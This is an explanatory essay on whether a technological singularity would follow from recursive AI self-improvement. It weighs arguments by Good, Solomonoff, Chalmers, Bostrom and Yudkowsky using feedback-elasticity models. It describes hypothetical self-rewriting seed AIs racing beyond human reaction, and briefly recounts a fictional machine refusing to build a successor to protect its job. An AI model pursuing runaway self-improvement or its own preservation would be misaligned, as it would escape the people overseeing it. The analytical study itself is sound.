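# The AI singularity as mechanism or prophecy: the arguments for sudden self-improvement and the arguments against

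## What is claimed, and what a mechanism would have to specify

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too deep for people to follow. The usual argument starts from the fact that people build AI systems by thinking. If a system could do some of that thinking, it could help build a better system, which could help more with the next. This loop is commonly called recursive self-improvement. Those who expect a singularity think the loop will produce AI far more intelligent than people, perhaps within years or even days. Those who doubt it often complain that nobody has explained how this would happen. Whether the complaint is fair depends on exactly what is claimed and what an explanation would have to specify.

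### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than the argument about AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) traced it to a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann described ever faster technological progress as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman machines. The word has since taken on at least three meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", sorted in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

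One is accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds itself up, because people use the methods of one stage to create the next and put more money into whatever works. His main evidence was the computing speed that a dollar buys, which by his figures doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. On this view, the singularity is the period when the growth curve looks vertical to the people living through it. Kurzweil adds in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that the growth rates "will still be finite". AI matters a great deal in his account, but he traces the accelerating trend back to the first living cells.

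Vinge instead meant a limit to prediction. Once technology creates minds greater than ours, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this idea with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This claim is about what forecasters can predict, and it could hold even if progress were slow after such minds arrived. Kurzweil rejects it because he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what comes after the singularity.

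The remaining meaning, the intelligence explosion, is the one at issue in any argument about mechanism. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky compares this self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

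Yudkowsky complained that people constantly switched between these meanings, although the strong versions contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend smoothly to 2099 has denied both that the future beyond superhuman AI is unpredictable and that progress will jump to a faster pace once machines do the inventing. So a century of steadily cheaper computation is little evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up.

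### Four claims inside the intelligence explosion

Even within this narrower subject, people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, surveyed these uses. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any feedback from AI models into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without any human involvement. One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has arrived and another that it is years away, even if they agree on the facts.

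The same two researchers and seven other economists tried to clear this up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase as a technical term and define four separate things:

1. A feedback loop exists when what a system puts out today goes back into it as an input tomorrow.
2. AI can do the research when AI systems can, on their own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers.
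3. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI speeding up while every outside input, such as staff or computing power for training, stays flat.
4. Growth to infinity in finite time is what it sounds like: capability passes every possible level before some fixed date.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity. Most people use the phrase more loosely. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, uses it to mean rapid and accelerating progress. That sense is more useful, since hardly anyone expects a literal infinity.

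A feedback loop can exist even if AI can't do the research. Engineers have used computers to design the next computers for decades, and for most of that time no computer could have done the engineer's job. A language model that writes much of the code at an AI company is also part of a feedback loop, but someone may still have to decide which experiment the code should run and whether the result means anything.

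AI that can do the research does not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration, although Good wrote as if it did. Replacing every researcher with a machine of equal skill does not make the next discovery easier to find. If the difficulty of discoveries grows faster than the machines' ability, progress slows even with machines doing all the research. It can also stall for lack of something the machines cannot supply by thinking, such as the computing power for experiments.

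The reverse implication also fails. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the number of human researchers to stay flat, not to fall to zero. A fixed staff with ever better AI assistants could in principle meet the definition even if no machine could do some of the work.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Whether a loop fizzles or runs away depends on its strength, which economists measure with an elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.5.

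For AI, the quantity to watch is algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 on one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2. The elasticity that matters is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when A is 1% higher.

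Suppose the answer is always the same number, p, and all outside inputs stay fixed. Then

dA/dt = A^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. Start from A = 1, in whatever units of time you like. Three values of p give three quite different futures.

| p | A at time t | First doubling takes | Second doubling | Third doubling | A at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 3.8 |
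| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 400 |

With p = 0.5, a system twice as good improves only about 1.4 times as fast. It has twice as far to go for its next doubling, so that doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. A grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The equation has no term for human involvement, so even a fully automated laboratory could follow this curve.

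With p = 1, a system that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, which is what people mean by a steady technological trend. It requires p to be exactly 1, so it would be something of a coincidence for a feedback loop to produce it unaided. In real industries, steady exponential growth usually requires an ever larger research effort.

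With p = 1.5, doubling A makes it grow about 2.8 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to exactly 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time, and the formula gives infinity at t = 2. The curve is not dramatic for the first half of that period. At t = 1, A has reached 4, compared with 2.7 for the exponential.

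The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is an elasticity of 1. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this elasticity is the sum of the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which may be weak if the easy ideas have gone, and the effect of a loop through AI itself. The strength of the loop is how much 1% more efficiency raises AI capability, multiplied by how much 1% more capability speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4 and the two links in the loop are 0.9 and 0.8. The total is then 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12, and progress accelerates. If the last link is 0.6 instead, the total is 0.94, and the acceleration dies out. Because a fairly small disagreement about one link can reverse the conclusion, the paper's rough estimate that the loop currently falls short, though it seems to be strengthening, should not be treated as settling the question.

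Self-sustaining acceleration does not imply growth to infinity in finite time either. The p = 1.5 curve reaches infinity only because p stays at 1.5 for ever. If instead dA/dt = A ln A, starting from A = e (about 2.7), the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1 but falls towards it. The solution is A = e^(e^t), the "double exponential" that Kurzweil claimed to see in the history of computing. Its growth rate rises without limit, yet A is finite on every date. At t = 2, for example, A is about 1,600.

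In practice, a bigger worry is that the elasticity will drop below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and give two ways it could happen. First, there may be little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses half of what the chip can deliver, its efficiency can at most double. Second, AI may help with only part of the job. If two processes each take half of the computation and AI eliminates the computation for one of them, the total falls by half and then stops falling until something improves the other process. A growth spurt could still matter enormously, but it ends. A formula that goes to infinity at a particular date is best taken as a sign that it will break down before then.

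### What would count as a mechanism

An explanation has to specify more than the strength of the feedback, and philosophers of science have studied what else it needs, mostly in biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting conditions to some end condition. Its standard example is the signal between two nerve cells, in which the first cell releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to the second cell and alter its electrical charge. The description identifies the part involved in each step and what it does to the next part. Where nobody can name the activity, the account has a "missing arrow", and the paper calls an account with such gaps a mechanism sketch.

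A sketch of a mechanism can be sound even if it is incomplete. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It correctly showed where the energy came from and where the assembly happened, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the links of the protein chain, in the right order. James Watson's diagram of early 1954 filled that gap by having the amino acids drop into holes of different shapes along a strand of RNA. This was intelligible but false, because RNA has no such holes. An account of the singularity can also leave out a step or fill it in wrongly, so whether anyone has specified a mechanism is a different question from whether the singularity will occur.

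The definition should be applied with caution. Machamer and colleagues confined themselves to neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether their analysis extends to minds and societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists theirs as one of three commonly cited characterisations and notes that philosophers in this tradition mostly avoid strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Mechanisms are also supposed to work regularly, while a singularity would presumably happen once. But the step inside it would repeat, as each generation of AI helps to make the next, and that step is what needs explaining. The analysis suggests five questions about it.

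1. What does the improving? It might be one program that rewrites its own code, a large workforce of AI agents, or a company in which people and models work together. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" in self-improvement is.
2. What is improved? Forethought separates AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software can change in the time it takes to train a model, while more chips may mean building factories. Skill at AI research could also race ahead while other skills lag.
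3. Where does the new ability come from? A system has to produce ideas its predecessor could not, and something has to distinguish the good ones from the bad. Salvaggio presses the second half of this: some signal has to stand in for human judgement.
4. How strong must the feedback be? An elasticity above 1 is the condition for acceleration, but someone still has to say why the real figure should be above it.
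5. What would stop it? A mechanism has end conditions, whether a physical ceiling, a scarce input or a point where the improvements run out.

A prophecy gives the outcome and leaves these questions open, even when it includes a date. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but those dates do not explain how it would arise.

He did offer more than a date. He named four candidates for the improver: computers, networks, people closely linked to computers, and biologically enhanced people. He also said that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would level off and the runaway would never start. He was less specific about where the ability would come from, mostly giving reasons to expect it rather than the steps that would produce it. He rested his forecast largely on the steady progress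 of computer hardware, and expected the software to take many false starts and much experiment. He also thought it would very likely be easier to amplify human intelligence than to build a mind from nothing, because in people the hardest problems are already solved. The essay is a sketch, and its largest gap is the strength of the feedback, on which the runaway depends. He said only that progress driven by greater intelligence would be much more rapid, and that he saw no reason why it would not produce still greater intelligence on a shorter timescale.

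## The argument that machines able to design machines would set off an explosion

### Good's inference

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fills one paragraph of a paper about fifty pages long. Set out as numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
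3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good moves from "could design even better machines" to the explosion with only the word "unquestionably". An explosion requires each better machine to design one that is better still, for many generations, without the gains dwindling or the design work taking longer and longer, and none of this follows from the definition.

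Even the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines needs more support. Presumably the reasoning is that people built the first one, so a better designer than any person could improve on their work. But thousands of engineers would have built it together, and a machine that is better than each of them individually may not be better than all of them combined. Good does say the machine would "far surpass" any person, which might be enough, but he doesn't say how large the margin would need to be.

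Good does address two possible objections. The first comes from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. This is the closest he comes to quantifying the returns on effort, but he gives no reasoning for it. It also concerns what people could buy with more money, which may differ from what the machine could achieve through its own work.

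Most of the paper is about how the first ultraintelligent machine might think. Good expected it to be a vast artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. He started from Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that become active together when a person has a thought. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that can stay active unconsciously and help trigger the next assembly. In his account, what a sentence means to a brain or a machine depends on which subassemblies it leaves active, and therefore on which thoughts it makes more likely to follow.

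Storing meanings instead of wordings also saves space. If every idea has a hundred possible wordings, a memory that linked wordings would need 10,000 links for each link between two ideas. Good thought a neural network might learn to work with meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Each artificial synapse would have a small chance of growing stronger after a successful use and a small chance of weakening after a period without use.

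This was a good guess about machine learning for 1964, but it describes a machine that people would build, and Good warns that he has no blueprint even for that. Of the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, he asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He therefore gives no mechanism for the explosion itself. He still thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and lead to an explosion.

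### Solomonoff's growing community of machine scientists

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) modelled the explosion with a pair of equations instead of asserting that it would "unquestionably" happen. He also compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists, which avoids the problem of comparing them with a lone engineer. His model begins once there are enough human-level machines to match that community, a number he put at about ten thousand.

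Let c be the size of the community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the equation for c, money buys artificial scientists, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the equation for x, the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar normally doubles every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. If the community is twice as large, the doubling takes two years.

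Put together, the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the squared term is much larger than the other terms. A community twice the size then grows four times as fast (an elasticity of about 2). Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and c reaches infinity in finite time.

Setting R = 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community. The equation then reaches infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21. (Solomonoff's printed times are slightly longer.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from machines designing better machines.

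Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations had broken down. He still thought it very likely that, with R = 0.1, the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. But anyone who distrusts the equations near the infinity has good reason to distrust that forecast too, because most of the growth comes just before it. On his equation, the community is only 1.9 times its original size after five years and about 12 times after ten, and it passes 100 times roughly six weeks before the infinity. In the twelve months leading up to that point, the computing power that a dollar buys has to rise about ninetyfold.

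The model's weak point is its assumption that doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate at which computing improves, however advanced computers already are. The model also leaves out manufacturing, so new ideas turn directly into cheaper hardware. Solomonoff knew that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" when it came to undiscovered technologies.

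In an afterthought, he suggested that the loop might be stronger than he had assumed. Two scientists who communicate well produce far more than two who work apart, and the parts of one large machine could share all their information. Multiplying a machine's capacity by n might then multiply its scientific output by much more than n. This is a reasonable conjecture about teamwork, but it leaves open whether the discoveries themselves get harder.

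### Chalmers's chain of designers

In Solomonoff's equations, the number of machines grows, but no single machine has to become more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers growth in intelligence. He separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers run on ever faster processors. Either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, if the designers need two years of their own time to double processor speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole series is over within four years.

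Chalmers defines three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
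4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". The timetable is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

He has two main arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, ought to be able to do it much faster.

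To get from AI to AI+, the method that produced the AI has to be extendible, which means that people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people could improve the algorithm or run the process for longer. He also thinks emulated brains could help to find an extendible method even if emulation is not one itself. Because the definition includes "easily", anyone who grants that AI will come from an extendible method has also granted AI+. The argument therefore depends on whether the method that reaches human level will be extendible.

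The step from AI+ to AI++ makes Good's explosion explicit. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system from then on can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough steps lead to superintelligence. The argument is a valid mathematical induction.

The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and can build a system that scores 110. That system is 10% more intelligent than people, so under the thesis it can build one at least 10% better than the best people can build, with a score of at least 121. That one can build a system that scores 133. At this rate, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

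Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. There is no explosion, even though each machine designs one more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers gives some reasons to expect proportionality. He thinks a 10% increase in relevant abilities would lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing's computer, though remarkable, was not better than Turing at designing computers. The thesis depends on gains carrying over to the successor's own ability to design, and critics of the singularity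 have since challenged this premise directly.

The thesis also depends on how you measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3, so a tenfold gain at each step becomes a gain of one point. He restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence. Intuition works well enough for comparing people with mice, but it is a poor guide to how much more intelligent one superhuman machine is than another.

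The induction also doesn't establish how long the process would take. If each of the 49 generations took a year, the hundredfold gain would take about half a century. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding a separate premise, that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Faster hardware would shorten the thinking in each generation, but it might not shorten the building and testing.

### Defeaters, and abilities other than design

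Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. War, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines to stop could all be defeaters. He considers lack of motivation the most likely one. When he discussed deliberate prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the development of such systems, because a foreign power might then develop them first.

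Chalmers is careful not to define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, which would make the argument nearly empty. He says resource limits could still count either as defeaters or as a sign that the system never had the capacity to begin with, and that the choice hardly matters for his purposes. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants a mechanism, because if a shortage of computing power is a defeater, the conclusion holds only where computing power is plentiful, and the argument has assumed away one of the main reasons for doubt. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of resources such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

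He also shows that the argument does not need a single thing called intelligence. All it requires is some ability G, such as programming, for which more G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Then G explodes. Other abilities explode with it only if they are correlated with G, and Chalmers treats this as an open question for each ability. It seems more plausible for doing science than for being happy. (A better designer might not be happier, but it might be better at designing happy systems, and that would be enough.)

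He requires only a weak correlation. For any level of another ability, H, some level of G must be high enough to produce it. If each extra point of H needs ten times as much G, and G rises 10% a generation, H gains a point about every 24 generations. H then rises at a constant rate even though G grows exponentially. So an explosion in programming ability might bring only fairly ordinary progress in medicine or diplomacy.

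### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, describes optimization power as the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is for that effort to produce gains. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it can supply more, and past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, it supplies most. Each gain in intelligence then increases the main source of effort for the next gain.

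To see what this does, use the linear version that Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adapted from Bostrom. The system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and outsiders contribute a fixed amount, β:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / recalcitrance

These numbers are only for illustration. Let I start at 1, with α = 1 and β = 9, so that outsiders do 90% of the work at first. Recalcitrance starts at 10. It stays there in one run and rises with intelligence in the other, as 9.5 + I/2.

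| Years | Intelligence, constant recalcitrance | Intelligence, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 13 |
| 20 | 65 | 28 |
| 30 | 192 | 44 |
| 40 | 537 | 61 |

With constant recalcitrance, the crossover comes at I = 9, after about six years, without a sudden jump. The outside team gradually matters less. Removing it would cut the pace of improvement by 90% at the start, but by less than 5% after thirty years. Growth settles towards 10% a year whatever the outside team does.

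Benthall calls this exponential curve the intelligence explosion, but its doubling time settles at about seven years and gets no shorter. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, this is the borderline case, in which the elasticity rises to 1 but never exceeds it. The doublings would speed up without outside help only if recalcitrance fell as intelligence rose.

When recalcitrance rises, the system reaches the crossover about a year later and then takes over the work in much the same way. After forty years it supplies 87% of the effort. Yet it never gains more than two points a year, because the difficulty of further improvement rises in step with its ability to improve itself. Growth approaches a straight line, so a system can do nearly all the work of improving itself without setting off an explosion.

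So everything depends on recalcitrance, and here Bostrom's case is weak. He argues partly that a new human-level system might find easy gains, such as buying more hardware or reading the internet. A comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* replies in substance, and I think correctly, that these gains happen once and that developers will probably have used them up on the way to human level.

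Language models took in much of the internet long before they could do a researcher's job. One complaint in the same discussion is that the chapter gives no scale for how far optimization power would grow or where the crossover would lie. Many projects attract more effort as they become promising without taking off.

A deeper difficulty is that intelligence and recalcitrance have no units. Without them, recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress, and the formula can't be wrong. If a system works hard on itself and improves slowly, for example, the formula implies only that its recalcitrance was high. The formula makes a prediction only when somebody estimates recalcitrance before seeing the progress.

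Benthall considers whether self-improvement could cause an explosion in one ability, prediction. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on data can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its accuracy cannot exceed that of a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data, and getting data requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-improvement through algorithms alone is too limited to cause an explosion.

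The point about data is good, but the one about ceilings is weaker, because a ceiling doesn't matter until you get near it. The field has always had ceilings, and it still made large recent gains in algorithmic efficiency. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive.

### What the arguments establish

Chalmers's argument is valid if proportionality holds, and Bostrom's if recalcitrance stays low enough. Solomonoff's infinity follows from his equations. Each conclusion depends on an assumption about how much one gain in ability helps produce the next, and some of these assumptions are stronger than others. Equal percentage gains in generations of equal length give steady exponential growth, an elasticity of 1. With constant recalcitrance, the elasticity approaches 1 from below. In Solomonoff's equations, it approaches 2. The true figure, which might instead be 0.5, depends on how hard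 it is to find improvements to AI. That is an empirical question, and reasoning about the word "intelligence" can't settle it.

The arguments better support a more modest claim, that intelligence above the human level is possible. It would be odd if evolution had stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence, and people who deny that machines could ever pass the human level should explain why the limit would be there. But the modest claim is compatible with slow improvement. Chalmers says that opponents of the explosion should specify the obstacle they have in mind. Diminishing returns is a specific answer, and it requires neither an upper limit on intelligence nor a catastrophe.

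Opponents can also overreach, because the loop does not have to run forever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, which requires only a finite improvement. Chalmers likewise needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. To refute either version, opponents would have to show that returns diminish before the machines have improved very far, not just that they diminish eventually.

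## The case for a sudden takeoff by one system that rewrites itself

Good's argument began with a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything, but Yudkowsky thinks a takeoff could start with a much less capable one. Since about 2001 he has written about a seed AI, an imagined first program that is barely able to improve its own design and could be poor at almost everything else. A commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page of objections and replies, suggests that a seed AI might start without understanding ordinary language and add that ability after a few rounds of other improvements.

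Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He expects that, past some threshold, the gains would be large and quick enough for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. In 2008 he thought this would take weeks or hours. By 2013 his estimates ranged from years to seconds, and he called the minimum conditions for starting the process a great open uncertainty.

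### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's central claim is that earlier processes of improvement did little to improve themselves. Natural selection built better brains, but those brains did little to improve natural selection, which went on testing random mutations and recombinations without foresight throughout the evolution of mammals. Human culture then produced agriculture, writing, science and computers, but people could not use these gains to make their neurons faster, and their brains kept roughly the same size and layout.

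A seed AI could make that kind of investment. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory runs on the old one. It can install the new algorithm and approach the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compares this to buying more bonds with the interest from a bond. Your money compounds, whereas if you spent the interest, your total income would rise in a straight line.

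Some of his readers objected that people have been improving the process of improvement for centuries. The scientific method changed how people make discoveries, and computers help to design computers. He replied that these tools don't change the brain's own algorithms, and that those algorithms contribute most to discoveries. The difference is real, but a tool that saves a researcher half a day still speeds up research, even if the researcher's brain stays the same. His distinction is a reason to expect a different growth curve from a system that rewrites its own algorithms, but it doesn't show how different the curve would be.

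Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing speeds continued along the same line after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. That would require chips to become harder to improve at exactly the rate that their designers became more capable. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a group of minds running a million times as fast as ours. In about 21 of our hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next chip. But they might need months to build it, so the example counts against Kurzweil's steady line more than it supports any particular faster one.

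### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky developed much of this argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two and their colleagues later collected in one volume. Hanson expected gradual change, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In one of the debate's posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) began a list of ways steady effort can produce a sudden gain.

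In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses, which let some people specialise. Change became much faster, although people were no more intelligent than before.

In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input. A nuclear chain reaction is his example.

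An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Evolution has occasionally produced something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make far more kinds of protein than those it first evolved to make.

Recursion occurs when the thing being improved is also doing the improving, as with the program that rewrites its own memory.

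Of these, only recursion would be new with AI. The others explain why progress might be uneven, but they don't show that large gains would keep coming. Yudkowsky says that cascades are very hard to predict, and that insights do not quite cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

### The Chicago Pile comparison

Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before.

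If k is below 1, a single stray neutron leads to a limited number of neutrons in all:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That makes 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time, the reading climbed and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would not level off. k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, enough time for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

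At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. In the pile, 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. Yudkowsky says that if the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had alone brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

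In an AI project, the equivalent of prompt neutrons would be gains that can be put to work immediately, such as better code or rented computers. New chip factories are more like the delayed ones. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain costs far more than the last and self-improvement dies out.
- With k slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react.
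- With prompt k well above 1 there is an intelligence explosion, which is over before anyone could build a new chip factory.

He expects the explosion partly because small, quick gains beat large, slow ones when they can be reinvested. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, compounded hourly, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year.

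The pile shows that a small change in the strength of a feedback loop can make a huge difference to the result, and that this difference may be hard to predict from earlier output. An observer who knew no physics and had seen the reading level off all day would have expected it to level off again. But this doesn't show that AI has a comparable threshold. One fission doesn't make the next one harder, whereas a programmer who has fixed a piece of code can't fix it again for the same gain. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difference. He also says that he isn't arguing by analogy, and that nobody understands cognitive algorithms as well as Fermi understood uranium.

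One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* thought the Fermi story supported Hanson's side of the debate, because Fermi had a well-tested theory that made a precise prediction, and Hanson was the one claiming to have such a theory. Another reader disputed this but agreed that, without a model that gives numbers, the story only makes a takeoff plausible, which seems a fair judgement.

The pile is also not an example of self-sustaining acceleration, because its doubling time stayed at two minutes, which makes its elasticity exactly 1. For AI's doubling time to get shorter, each generation would also have to find improvements faster than the last, or find more of them. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this might happen comes from human evolution.

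### What human evolution suggests

Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and much the same anatomy. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, and humans have since travelled to the Moon. So a modest change in hardware, together with better "software", seems to have brought a very large gain in ability.

Yudkowsky finds no sign in the fossil record that each step towards human intelligence was ten times as hard as the one before. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier, smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If evolution, a blind process, could get steady returns from improving brains, he argues, then a designer that understood what it was doing, and became better at it with every success, should get accelerating returns.

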